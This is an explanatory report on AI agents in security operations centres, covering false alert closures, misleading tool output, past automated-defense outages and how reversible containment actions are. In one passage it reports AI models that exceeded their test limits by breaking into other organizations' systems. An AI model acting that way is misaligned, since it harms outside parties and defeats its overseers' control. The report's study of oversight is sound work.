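Many of the errors followed searches that found nothing. One design, which picks each search based on the previous result, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, but only 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result can mean that nothing happened, or that the agent searched for the wrong name or the wrong hour. For example, an agent that looks for new mailbox rules under a misspelling of the accountant's username will find none, so it may close the alert.

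Asking the agent to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. In one design, the self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. The agents ran about as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating it, although nobody else is likely to check a closed alert.

Tsegai and colleagues then built an agent system to address these faults. One agent investigates and proposes a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without seeing the first one's private reasoning, and a third decides. The third needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. With the same model, the system dismissed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, close to the 18.0% that belonged to the attack, so it wasted little of the analysts' time.

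This suggests that a SOC can greatly reduce false closures without waiting for a better model. But Tsegai and colleagues designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts they used to test it, so it may do less well on other alerts. Nearly all the attack alerts came from scans of a web server, which are a small part of what intruders do. The attack alerts also belonged to a single campaign. A SOC can dismiss 40% of an attack's alerts and still catch the attacker from the others, so the error rates overstate how many attacks would go unnoticed.

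### Trusting a tool that says all is well

Agents get much of their evidence from other security tools, which can be wrong too. The October 2026 study *Trusting the Tool* tested how language models respond to such errors. It gave models pieces of C and C++ code with notes from an automated code checker, and asked them to decide whether the code had a security flaw. Some notes were true, while others falsely listed a necessary safety check as present or as missing. The models could have detected either error by reading the code.

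False assurances did more harm than false warnings. One model found 75% of the flawed pieces of code when the notes were true and 64% when they were falsely reassuring. For some other models, the drop was as large as 19 percentage points. False warnings never significantly reduced accuracy, and they raised the first model's accuracy from 67% to 79% on code that had already been fixed. The warning led the model to look for the supposedly missing check, and it found the check in place.

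The pattern held on average across seven more models from four vendors, several of them released in 2026. Two of the models tested earlier were not misled, apparently because they labeled most code flawed regardless of the notes. Telling models to be skeptical did not reliably help. It worked better to have the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then show it which notes had failed the check. This recovered 12 percentage points of accuracy for one model and about half as much for a second, though the second gain could have been chance.

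Judging code is different from investigating a login, and no comparable experiment has used SOC alerts. Still, the agents that closed alerts after empty searches made a similar mistake, because they treated finding no threats as evidence of safety. If agents share this weakness with the analysts in Microsoft's trial, human review will help least in the cases where agents make this mistake. Suppose the EDR on the accountant's laptop has stopped working and reports no threats. The agent may accept that report and close the alert, and an analyst who reviews the closure will see a clean scan and a confident explanation.

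## What has happened when automated defenses made mistakes?

Automated defenses were acting against legitimate targets long before they used language models. The best-documented cases involve rules that security vendors wrote and that ran on customers' machines without human approval. Those rules couldn't plan or investigate as an agent does, but losing computers to a bad rule leaves an organization in much the same position as losing them to a bad agent. The older cases are therefore useful evidence of how far such mistakes spread and how hard they are to repair.

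### McAfee's update of April 2010

McAfee's antivirus software recognized viruses by comparing files with a list of patterns, which the company updated almost daily. On April 21, 2010, a new pattern meant for a virus called W32/Wecorl.a also matched svchost.exe, a legitimate file that Windows needs to run, so the software blocked, quarantined or deleted it. Bruneau reported that day in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (2010) that computers with one common version of Windows XP lost their network connections and restarted repeatedly. US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, published a notice, *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), that listed the symptoms, including a "denial-of-service condition", a term security staff normally use for the result of an attack.

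McAfee's software acted on the pattern match alone. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* reports that the company said a change to its test environment had let the faulty file through. Jason (2010), who worked in IT at an affected organization, writes in *Follow-up* that a visiting McAfee engineer explained the change to him. The engineer said a colleague had altered the test environment to match the systems of a government defense customer and had not changed it back, which hid the problem on Windows XP.

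The people best placed to stop the update worked at McAfee, and they had to do it before release. Afterwards the company could not quickly withdraw the file, which it had already copied to many servers. Many customers also used a McAfee tool that pushed updates to every computer on their network. Bruneau thought this tool had spread the faulty file faster, and it could not deliver the correction to computers that had gone offline. In most cases somebody had to walk to each of these computers, start it in a restricted mode and copy files onto it by hand. One person who replied to Bruneau reported losing the computers of almost all of 600 users in a head office and call centers.

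McAfee said the update had affected fewer than one in 200 of its business customers, but IEEE Spectrum reports that the company refused to say how many computers that was. Outside guesses went as high as 300,000. The same article cites an estimate of 30 minutes of manual work per computer, so repairing 300,000 computers would have taken 150,000 hours. Jason reports that the disruption to organizations lasted from a few hours to a few days.

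McAfee's engineer advised customers to wait before installing each update, or to try it on a few computers first. Jason noted that if everybody waits, nobody finds the fault. Waiting also leaves computers exposed to any new virus the update was supposed to catch. Many offices on the US West Coast probably escaped the faulty update only because it came out early in their morning.

### Microsoft Defender's missing shortcuts

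On January 13, 2023, Microsoft Defender began deleting shortcuts from the Start menus and taskbars of office computers. Microsoft's own account, *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023), attributes the deletions to faulty updates. Defender has a rule that stops macros, which are small programs inside Office documents, from calling certain Windows functions. The updates made this rule match harmless files, mainly shortcuts.

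The damage was much milder than in 2010, since deleting a shortcut leaves the program in place. Customers also had more say, because the rule has an audit mode, in which it only records what it would have done, and a block mode, in which it acts. Only customers in block mode lost files. They had in effect given the rule a standing authorization, and then an update changed what it matched without changing its name or setting. An organization that approves an AI agent has a similar problem when the vendor replaces the agent's underlying model.

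Microsoft released a corrected update by the next day, which stopped the deletions but did not restore any shortcuts. It also published a recovery script that could recreate the shortcuts for many of the affected applications, but not all, and was still revising it on January 23, ten days after the deletions. Some users wrote their own fixes after having trouble with Microsoft's, according to ITPro's *Microsoft releases scripts to restore shortcuts deleted in faulty Windows Defender update*. Woodgate gives no total for the machines affected, but one of his database queries checks whether a customer has more than 10,000 devices with the rule switched on, so Microsoft evidently expected some cases to be large.

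### The Entra lockouts of April 2025

The real case closest to that of the accountant's account involved Microsoft Entra ID, a service many companies use to sign in their employees. *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) gives Microsoft's explanation. On Friday, April 18, the company discovered that it had been recording some users' refresh tokens, the digital passes that keep a person signed in, when it should have recorded only information about them. It canceled the tokens as a precaution, and in doing so accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked.

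The effect depended on each customer's settings, because organizations can tell Entra to block accounts that it considers risky. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025) describes a Reddit thread in which one administrator reported that around half a dozen users were blocked and that their risk rating had jumped from zero to high with no suspicious login to explain it. Another person got an error code that pointed to an access policy. At least some of the lockouts therefore happened because a customer's standing rule was applied correctly to false evidence from Microsoft.

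The Office 365 for IT Pros article says its writer was also locked out on the Saturday morning. The writer suspected a false alarm but reset the password anyway, rather than risk that it had leaked, and got back in. Resetting one account took less time than finding out what had happened. The article says Microsoft's service health dashboard showed nothing about a problem with Entra. TechRadar found that customers were getting different explanations, and that one was told of a regional outage that nobody had reported or logged. The date is also unclear. Microsoft said the alerts occurred on Sunday between 4 and 9 a.m. UTC, but the writer's log shows the block a day earlier. Microsoft told TechRadar that it had notified every affected customer.

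Requiring an analyst to approve these suspensions probably would not have helped much. The analyst would have seen a warning from Microsoft that the password had leaked, and would have had no independent way to check it. The number of warnings might have been a better clue than the content of any one warning, especially where the users had nothing else in common.

### Why CrowdStrike's outage is a different kind of failure

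On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out new detection data that its EDR product could not process. The product tried to read a piece of data that wasn't there, and because it runs deep inside Windows, this crashed the whole computer. People often cite the outage as a warning about automated response, but the software had not mistaken anything for an attack, so there was no decision for an analyst to overrule.

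The outage shows how quickly security software can spread a fault. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty detection data after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed by then. Many of them needed a technician to repair them in person. CrowdStrike took about ten days to restore the number of working installations to roughly 99% of the usual level. Some customers had chosen to stay one version behind on the software, but that setting did not apply to updates to detection data, so it gave them no protection.

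### The outages of November 2026

Within a week in November 2026, Microsoft's email service, US air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase's payments and an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) all failed. Officials and companies ruled out cyberattacks, and suspicion turned to the rush to fix software flaws. AI models now find such flaws very quickly, and defenders assume attackers have similar models. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff patch flaws that an Anthropic model had exposed.

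A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the failures at the NSA and at banks. Stanciuc relays a *Washington Sun* story in which three unnamed people said that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress much the same. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also blamed patching and upgrades in general terms (Tucker and Toropin, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*, 2026). Security officials gave a House committee a similar explanation (DiMolfetta, *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*, 2026). Outside experts interviewed by Reuters thought this explanation was likely (*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, 2026).

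The organizations themselves said less. The NSA attributed its outage to "routine maintenance" and gave no further detail. JPMorgan blamed a software bug that affected its internal hardware systems and called it an isolated incident, as Veiga reports in *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks* (2026). The bank did not mention a patch, but a patch can introduce a bug, so its account and Warner's may both be true. There may also have been fewer failures than "banking outages" implies. Forlini lists Bank of America and Wells Fargo among the banks that had outages, while a Chase spokesperson told Veiga that other banks were slow only in transactions with Chase. Free Press Journal's *JPMorgan Chase 'Resolves' Technical Outage That Delayed Customer Transactions* reports that Chase's transactions were back to normal by Monday evening, the same day.

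Microsoft's later, more detailed explanation of its outage doesn't fit the patching story well. Its *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated November 20, attributes the outage to a dormant Windows defect in a configuration that only its email service used. The defect made servers freeze when three ordinary conditions coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved onto the same servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. The maintenance may have included patching. When servers froze, the service automatically sent their traffic elsewhere, presumably to servers that were already busy. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, adds that a system meant to contain the failure did not work. Email was down for almost 24 hours, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

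Officials have supported the patching explanation for the NSA. It is plausible for JPMorgan, though the bank has not confirmed it, and it looks weak for Microsoft. Veiga attributes the air traffic control failure to a malfunctioning router that overwhelmed an aging system.

If Warner's office is right, these outages tested human oversight under pressure. People approved or applied the patches, and no AI agent acted alone. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that the volume of fixes pushes staff to install some that can break things, and that staff don't always have time to test them all. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, said that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches." Neither was describing what happened inside the NSA or JPMorgan, and Forlini notes that outsiders don't know what the AI tools had shown the staff.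 But the approvers they describe are short of time and information, like the analyst with 200 containment requests.

Steinhauer doesn't regard the outages as a failure. He compares patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but much better than letting the bridge collapse. He may well be right, since a bank can recover a day of transactions lost to a bad patch but may lose far more if it leaves a known flaw open. People make the same argument for fast containment.

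### Target, where the automatic response was switched off

In 2013, intruders entered the retailer Target's network with login details stolen from a heating and refrigeration contractor, and put software on its cash registers to copy customers' card numbers. On November 30 they began to install more malware to send the numbers out. A detection tool from the security company FireEye raised an alert about it. *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported the following March that the tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but that Target's security team had turned that function off.

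Monitoring staff in Bangalore passed the alert on to Target's SOC in Minneapolis, which did not act on it. Target later said that its team had evaluated the activity and decided that it did not need immediate follow-up. More alerts came on December 2. The company began its investigation only after the US Justice Department contacted it on December 12, and it removed most of the malware by December 15. By then the intruders had taken about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million people. Target eventually put its costs at $292 million before insurance.

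Turning off automatic deletion was understandable. The tool was fairly new to Target, and a security chief at another company told *Businessweek* that teams typically want to make the final decision themselves. McAfee's update three years earlier was a good reason to want that. Deletion might not have stopped the theft, because the intruders installed several versions of their malware and the tool might have missed one. But it would have slowed them down during a period when nobody was obstructing them.

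Keeping a person in the loop made sense only if that person would act. Target in effect required human approval, and the request waited for two weeks. A SOC that turns off an automatic response should know how long its staff take to handle the alerts that response would have covered. In Target's case, measuring that time might have mattered more than whether the automatic response was on.

### Has an AI agent caused an outage like this?

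There seems to be no public account of a language-model agent causing an outage by responding to a supposed attack. The agent incidents that made news in 2026 did not involve agents defending a network. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI that went beyond the limits of their tests while attacking or looking for answers, in several cases by breaking into other organizations' systems. The article also covers agents that repair faults, with a hypothetical scenario from an engineer, Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, in which an agent tries to restore an unhealthy service and makes matters worse by acting repeatedly on its first mistake.

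Perhaps nothing serious has happened yet. If only about one SOC in seven lets AI contain anything without approval, and usually only in low-risk cases such as suspending a single mailbox, there have been few opportunities for a large mistake.

But smaller cases probably go unreported. When an agent wrongly locks out an accountant, the help desk restores the account and closes the ticket, and neither may ever learn that an AI agent was responsible. The SOC's own records could show the event as a policy block or as a precaution that turned out to be unnecessary. Even a larger mistake may look like an ordinary technical fault to outsiders. A company can truthfully tell customers only that its systems are down for maintenance, and the NSA said little more than that about a network used for classified work.

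The law does little to make such cases public. American breach-notification laws mostly apply when someone accesses personal data without permission, which is not what happens when a company's agent isolates one of its own servers. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive also covers loss of availability, so an essential service might have to report a large false containment. Those reports go to the authorities, though, and the public does not usually see them.

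Vendors are best placed to see mistakes across many customers, but they have little reason to disclose them. McAfee would not say how many computers were affected, even after the failure had made the news. Blackpoint Cyber did not say in its announcement what share of its suspensions were mistaken. A customer who complains publicly also has to admit that it gave the agent permission to take the action.

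Wrong closures are even less likely to become public, because they prompt no complaints from users. The McAfee, Defender and Entra failures came to light within hours because users could not work. Target's missed alert became public only because the stolen cards led investigators to the company, and reporters then asked what its security tools had recorded. Discovery can also be slow. According to TechTarget, one of the three break-ins by Anthropic's models that the company disclosed in July had gone undetected for months.

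The absence of public cases is therefore weak evidence that agents are safe. It may be stronger evidence that they don't cause the largest failures, since an error that took down thousands of computers at many companies would be hard to hide.

### Fast to spread, slow to repair

In the McAfee, Defender, Entra and CrowdStrike cases, one mistake at a vendor reached many customers at nearly the same time. The vendor stopped the mistake fairly quickly, but recovery took much longer because machines or accounts had to be restored one at a time.

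| Case | When the vendor stopped the error | How customers recovered | How long recovery took |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee, 2010 | Corrected file the same day | Mostly by hand at each computer | A few hours to a few days |
| Defender, 2023 | Corrected update by the next day | A script run on each computer | Script still under revision after 10 days |
| Entra, 2025 | After about five hours, by Microsoft's account | A password reset for each account | Not reported |
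| CrowdStrike, 2024 | After 78 minutes | Often by hand at each computer | About 10 days to reach 99% |

The faults also made it harder to deliver the fixes. McAfee's distribution tool needed the network connections that the faulty update had broken, and CrowdStrike's correction could not reach computers that crashed before they could download it. A SOC agent could cause the same problem if it isolated the server its administrators use to log in.

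Nobody at the affected organizations reviewed the individual actions. A junior analyst might have approved one request to quarantine an infected svchost.exe, but would surely have hesitated at 600 identical requests within a few minutes, because 600 computers rarely catch the same virus at once. An approval gate that shows each request separately, perhaps to different analysts, hides that pattern. A limit on how many machines an agent may isolate in an hour would contain such an error even if nobody noticed the pattern.

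Language-model agents may not fail in the same synchronized way. An agent investigates each case separately, so some of its mistakes should be scattered, locking one account or isolating one laptop at a time. Those mistakes would be easier to repair but also easier to overlook. However, many customers of one vendor use the same model, and an update can change its behavior for all of them overnight. Agents also draw on shared evidence, as Entra's customers did. If Microsoft sent out the same false alerts again, agents at a thousand companies might each investigate carefully, find Microsoft's warning about a leaked password, and suspend the account.

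## Which response actions can be undone?

If an agent wrongly suspends an accountant's email account, somebody can switch it back on in a minute, but if it wipes the accountant's laptop, some of the files may be gone for good. Sorting an agent's actions into reversible and irreversible ones is an obvious precaution, but vendors and researchers disagree about which actions belong where. Microsoft tells customers that they can undo every action its Defender product takes automatically to disrupt an attack, including isolating devices and disabling accounts. UnderDefense lists those two actions as irreversible. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026), a design for a SOC agent, classifies ending a session as reversible and disconnecting a machine as irreversible.

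Much of this disagreement is about what "undo" means. Microsoft is right that an analyst can release an isolated machine. UnderDefense also has a point, because releasing the machine doesn't restore the hours people lost.

### The parts of reversibility

The reversibility of a response action depends on at least five things: whether anyone can reverse the technical change, how long the reversal takes, what harm occurs in the meantime, whether the action destroys evidence, and whether it shows the attacker that the SOC has found them.

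*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exactly reversing the technical change. There must be a full record of the earlier state. Whoever is acting must already have the authority to restore it without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. If an agent suspends an accountant's account by mistake, the first condition is easy to meet, because the earlier state was "enabled". The second fails if the agent can disable accounts but only an administrator can enable them, and the third if a customer gave up waiting for the accountant's reply.

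Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, from "no effect" to "irreversible". They put changes to access, credentials and availability in the fourth, "hard to recover", which would include most containment actions. But such labels depend on assumptions, such as who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might see the change. When Sufi, with an AI's help, rated 148 general-purpose tools that the project had already classified, only 75 ratings matched the earlier ones, and these assumptions accounted for some of the differences.

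The time before things are back to normal is longer than the time it takes to press a button:

time to recover = time to notice + time to decide + time to reverse + time to restart work

If an agent wrongly isolates a laptop, the user might take five minutes to notice, the help desk might take 20 to confirm the mistake, and the release might take another five. The laptop would be isolated for half an hour, and most of that time would pass before anyone started the release.

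Even a correct response can destroy evidence or alert the attacker. Switching off a computer erases its memory, which holds the running programs, network connections and encryption keys, according to Portland State University's *Incident Response* course notes. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), joint advice from the authorities of five countries, warns against acting before responders have saved such data. It adds that a hasty response can alert attackers, who may then hide their tracks or set off ransomware. Attacks have become faster since 2020, which weakens the case for waiting, but an agent can still copy a machine's memory before taking any action that would erase it.

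### Ten actions compared

The table assumes the action was a mistake, except in the last column, which assumes a real attacker. The times are rough estimates for a SOC whose tools still work.

| Action | How to reverse it | Time to reverse | Harm in the meantime | Effect on evidence | Would an attacker notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a domain | Remove the block | Minutes | Staff can't reach a supplier or service | Small, but the SOC may lose sight of the attacker's traffic | Probably |
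| End a session | The user logs in again | Minutes | Unsaved work | Small | Yes, if using it |
| Disable an account | Enable it | Minutes | One person can't work, or an automated job fails | Small | At the next login |
| Isolate a laptop | Release it | Minutes, if it can receive the order | One person can't work | Keeps memory while the laptop stays on | Yes |
| Isolate a production server | Release it and restart whatever depends on it | Minutes to hours | Everyone who uses the server has to stop | Keeps memory while the server stays on | Yes |
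| Quarantine a file | Restore the saved copy | Minutes, until the copy expires | A program may stop working | Keeps the file | Possibly |
| Delete a file | Restore a backup, if there is one | Hours, or never | A program or document is missing | Destroys the file | Possibly |
| Wipe a machine | Rebuild it and restore a backup | Hours to days | Work since the last backup is lost | Destroys memory and disk unless someone copied them | Yes |
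| Rotate credentials | Give every user and program the new ones | Minutes to days | Programs with the old password fail | Small | At the next login |
| Close an alert | Reopen it | Seconds | An attacker, if there is one, carries on | Logs may expire before anyone looks | No |

Some of these reversals don't restore the earlier state. A user whose session is ended gets a new one, which is usually good enough. Waghmare and Sufi call such actions compensable. Rotating credentials is similar, since nobody should restore a password that an intruder may know. Rotation can also be slow. If attackers may have reached the server that controls logins on a Windows network, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its partners recommend resetting one especially sensitive account twice, and waiting for the first reset to spread across the network before starting the second.

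The same advice lists blocking domains and resetting passwords too early as common mistakes. Attackers can easily move to a new domain, where the SOC may no longer see them, and they often hold several passwords. An agent could therefore make an attacker harder to find by blocking the right domain, even if it can easily remove the block.

Many companies keep accounts in a directory on their own servers and copy them to a cloud service, so disabling an account may involve both systems. According to *Solving AD-Synced Identity Containment Challenge*, a page by the vendor ThreatDefence, an account disabled only in the cloud may not stay disabled, while one disabled only in the original directory may still have open cloud sessions. Whoever re-enables the account presumably has to check both systems too.

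Releasing an isolated machine normally takes one click, but the machine has to receive the command. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* warns that machines behind a web proxy may not recover from isolation, and that machines sending all their traffic through a VPN lose contact with Defender's cloud service once isolated. For isolated machines that stop responding, Microsoft provides a release script that runs only on Windows, works only on the machine it was made for, and expires after three days. Red Canary's support page *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation* notes that the release option may also be unavailable because the analyst's role lacks permission.

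### A hospital and a factory

Suppose an agent wrongly isolates the server that holds a hospital's medication records, and an analyst releases it 40 minutes later. Releasing the server restores every setting, but it can't undo the harm if a nurse who couldn't open a patient's record has already given the patient a drug they are allergic to. Isolating a server can also do lasting damage to factory equipment. If the controllers of a glass furnace lose contact with the server and shut off the heat, the glass may harden inside, and the company could still be repairing the furnace long after the network is back.

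These cases are hypothetical, but official guidance addresses the problem. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) tell agencies to consider how containment will affect their operations, how long it will last, and how services can continue while systems are isolated. The last point is easy to overlook because it doesn't involve the security tool. For example, a hospital can make isolation much less harmful by keeping an up-to-date printout of its medication records on each ward.

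When a mistaken action does harm quickly, even a short delay in reversing it can be too long. UnderDefense describes a network access control that nearly caused a disaster when it went live on a Hong Kong trading floor. The company says that only the ability to roll it back in fractions of a second prevented one.

Leaving the hospital's server connected is also risky, because if the alert was real, ransomware could make the same records unavailable for weeks.

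### A closed alert

Closing an alert doesn't stop anything from working, and anyone can reopen it, but reopening it doesn't undo the harm an intruder does in the meantime. Suppose the agent attributes the accountant's login to a holiday and closes the alert at 3:04. The intruder reads the mailbox for six weeks, learns which supplier is due a large payment, and sends an invoice with a different bank account number. The SOC reopens the alert when the supplier asks where its money is, but by then the company has lost the money and the intruder has copies of the mail.

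Here the time to reverse is a few seconds and the time to notice is six weeks. At Target, it was about two weeks.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that systems should describe "undo" by its consequences as well as the command, because restoring a file on one computer doesn't recall a version that has already been sent out. By that standard, a false closure is among the least reversible mistakes in the table, yet designers often treat closures as minor. Vallabhaneni and colleagues would require a person's approval to disconnect a machine, but their system archives low-confidence alerts, which people may review or ignore. Their safeguards include sending uncertain cases to a person and running a second detector alongside the first, but the agent missed 13% of attack events in their test on recorded network activity.

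A SOC also has limited time to correct a false closure. If it keeps its logs for 30 days and learns of the intrusion after 60, it can reopen the alert but may be unable to work out what the intruder did. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its partners recommend keeping logs for at least a year.

### Making actions easier to undo

A SOC can often replace an action with a milder one. Quarantining a suspicious file or email instead of deleting it keeps a copy that the SOC can restore until the quarantine period ends. If that period is 30 days and a program that needs the file runs once a quarter, nobody may notice the file is missing in time to restore it. The five-nation advice suggests reducing an account's privileges instead of disabling it when the SOC doesn't want to alert the attacker.

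If no milder action exists, the agent can save a snapshot before acting. *Parallax* (2026) proposes a design for AI agents that does this before overwriting or deleting files, changing settings or writing to a database. The paper acknowledges that a snapshot can't recall a sent email or undo a change in somebody else's system. If saving the snapshot fails, Waghmare and Sufi's system returns the action to its original class, so the agent can't rely on a missing backup.

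Restoring a snapshot can also destroy work. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, an agent edited a file, a colleague then edited it too, and the researchers restored the version from before the agent's change. This erased the colleague's edit in all eight cases. Merging the versions instead removed only the agent's edit in the four cases where the two had changed different paragraphs. In the other four, where both had changed the same line, the merge method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Similarly, if a SOC restored last night's copy of an order database to undo an agent's mistake, it would also lose this morning's orders.

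Automatic expiry limits the harm from mistakes that nobody notices. When Defender contains a user during an attack, Microsoft lifts the restriction within five days. Defender's automatic device isolation also has a built-in release. Five days is still a long time for a user contained by mistake, but a shorter limit could end the restriction before anyone has removed the intruder. Microsoft warns of the same risk when analysts release a machine too early.

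Partial isolation leaves some connections open. For example, an isolated Windows laptop can keep the classic versions of Outlook and Teams connected, but not the newer ones, so the user can still ask for help. For servers that a whole network depends on, such as those that handle logins, Defender can block particular ports and directions of traffic while the server keeps running. This causes less disruption than full isolation but contains the attack less completely, because an attacker may be able to use whatever remains open.

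Vallabhaneni and colleagues suggest that the agent write a rollback script for every action it proposes and attach it to the ticket. They also suggest testing each containment action on a simulated copy of the network to check that it wouldn't cut off something essential. Both ideas are sensible, but their published tests measured detection and speed, not whether the scripts or the simulation worked. Rollback is rare in research on AI agents more generally. *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of agents with lasting memory, found a way to roll anything back in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer included a way to reverse effects outside the agent.

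### When many small actions add up

Suspending one accountant's login disrupts little of the organization, but the disruption from isolating a server depends on what runs on it. Microsoft notes that isolating a server that hosts virtual machines cuts off all of them, so a single action may disconnect 30 systems.

Blast radius also depends on what has already happened. If a company has two servers that handle logins, isolating the first may have no visible effect, but isolating the second as well stops everybody from working. An agent that judges each request separately could find both acceptable.

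Actions that are easy to reverse individually can be very hard to reverse in bulk. If the help desk needs five minutes to check and restore an account, restoring 2,000 accounts will take 167 hours of work, or more than five working days for a team of four. A script could restore them in minutes, but it needs a reliable record of which accounts the agent disabled. Without one, it might also reactivate the accounts of former employees. And if an intruder controls a few of the disabled accounts, restoring them all lets the intruder back in.

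Microsoft says at least 99% of Defender's automatic containment decisions are correct. Even if that is true, the errors could happen at the same time, as they did in the Entra lockouts.

Staff can't begin to reverse an action until they know who or what took it, and they may not recognize a mass response as coming from their own tools. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes a 2025 incident in which Defender correctly responded to a stolen password by disabling the account and restricting logins on several machines. The analysts didn't know Defender had done this, so they mistook the restrictions for signs of a spreading attack and called in the security leadership.

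### A rollback has to survive the attack and the response

In *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, Enriquez (2026) showed that automated containment can lock an organization out of its own domain. In a test network, Microsoft Defender disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's, and left the domain inaccessible. Microsoft declined to comment on the research but told CSO Online that customers can reverse automated responses at any time. They can do so only while somebody still has a working account with enough authority. For example, lifting Defender's containment of a user requires one of Microsoft's most powerful administrator roles, which few people should have.

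Defender lets customers exempt chosen accounts from automatic action, although Microsoft's documentation advises against it because exemptions weaken protection. An emergency administrator account is probably worth exempting. It would also be valuable to an intruder, so it needs unusually strong protection and should stay unused until an emergency.

Attackers can also prevent a rollback. Ransomware that encrypts the backups along with the files leaves nothing to restore from, so the five-nation advice recommends keeping offline copies and testing them regularly. CISA recommends running the SOC's systems separately from the rest of the network and managing security tools over a separate channel. Otherwise, isolating the wrong server could cut off the console that analysts need to release it.

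A SOC should count an action as reversible only if its staff have undone it under realistic conditions. For example, they could isolate a test laptop behind the company's real proxy and VPN, then ask the night-shift analyst to release it.

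## When should an agent act without waiting for a person?

A mistaken containment action does some harm even if analysts can reverse it. Waiting for approval also does harm if the attack is real, because the intruder keeps working until somebody answers. Which harm is larger depends on the action, the evidence and how long a person takes to answer, but most of the public debate has focused on the speed of attacks.

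### How fast attackers move

Several security companies that investigate break-ins publish figures on how quickly intruders work. A common measure is breakout time, the time from an intruder's first access to their first move to another machine. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. ReliaQuest (2026), which sells AI agents for SOCs, reported an average of 34 minutes and the fastest at four minutes.

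Data theft usually comes later. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which covers more than 750 major incidents, gives 72 minutes from first access to data theft in the fastest cases. According to SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate*, these cases are the fastest quarter of intrusions, and the figure was 285 minutes a year earlier. A few thefts are much quicker. CrowdStrike's later *Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

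Sophos, another security company, reports slower attacks. In its analysis of 661 cases, *Nowhere, man* (2026), intruders took a median of 3.4 hours to go after Active Directory, the system that controls logins on a Windows network. They stole data about 79 hours after the attack began.

The shortest typical time is a median of 22 seconds between one criminal group's break-in and the handover to a second group, reported by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). In 2022, the median was more than eight hours. The 22 seconds cover only the handover, not any theft that follows. The handover is fast because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, which gives the second group access almost immediately. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, this division of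 labor appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations.

| Company | Period measured | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant (Kutscher) | Break-in to handover, where there was one | 22 seconds (median) |
| CrowdStrike | First access to another machine | 29 minutes (average) |
| ReliaQuest | First access to another machine | 34 minutes (average) |
| Palo Alto Networks | First access to data theft | 72 minutes (fastest quarter) |
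| Sophos | First access to an attempt on Active Directory | 3.4 hours (median) |
| Sophos | Start of attack to data theft | 79 hours |
| Mandiant (Kutscher) | Break-in to discovery | 14 days (median) |

These companies' figures cover different periods and kinds of victims, and none comes from a random sample of attacks. In the Sophos data, 84% of the organizations had fewer than 1,000 employees, while Mandiant's 14-day figure includes intrusions by spies who stayed hidden for months.

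Data on how fast people respond is poorer. ReliaQuest says that organizations contain threats within four minutes with AI and automation, and in 16 hours without them. Its announcement describes the 16 hours as both an upper limit and an average, but it can't be both. A year earlier, ReliaQuest put containment without automation at 6.3 hours, and it doesn't explain why manual work would now take two and a half times as long. In an example from outside the industry, the database attack at the Illinois supercomputing center, an analyst cut off the server almost three and a half hours after the first alert.

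That attack happened at night, as many do. Sophos found that intruders launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours, and that 37% of the attacks with a known time fell between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m.

### Who wants agents to act alone

The case for autonomy is that approval comes too late. If an intruder reaches a second machine in half an hour and a person takes hours to approve containment, the attack will have spread before anyone stops it. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike says that security teams "must operate faster than the adversary to win". Palo Alto Networks wants SOCs to contain threats "at machine speed", and ReliaQuest describes a race that manual response cannot win. *Autonomous AI Defense* (Aubley, 2026) argues that it is time to take AI "off the leash". CISA's call for advance authorization also supports autonomy, though an authorization can be much narrower than these slogans suggest.

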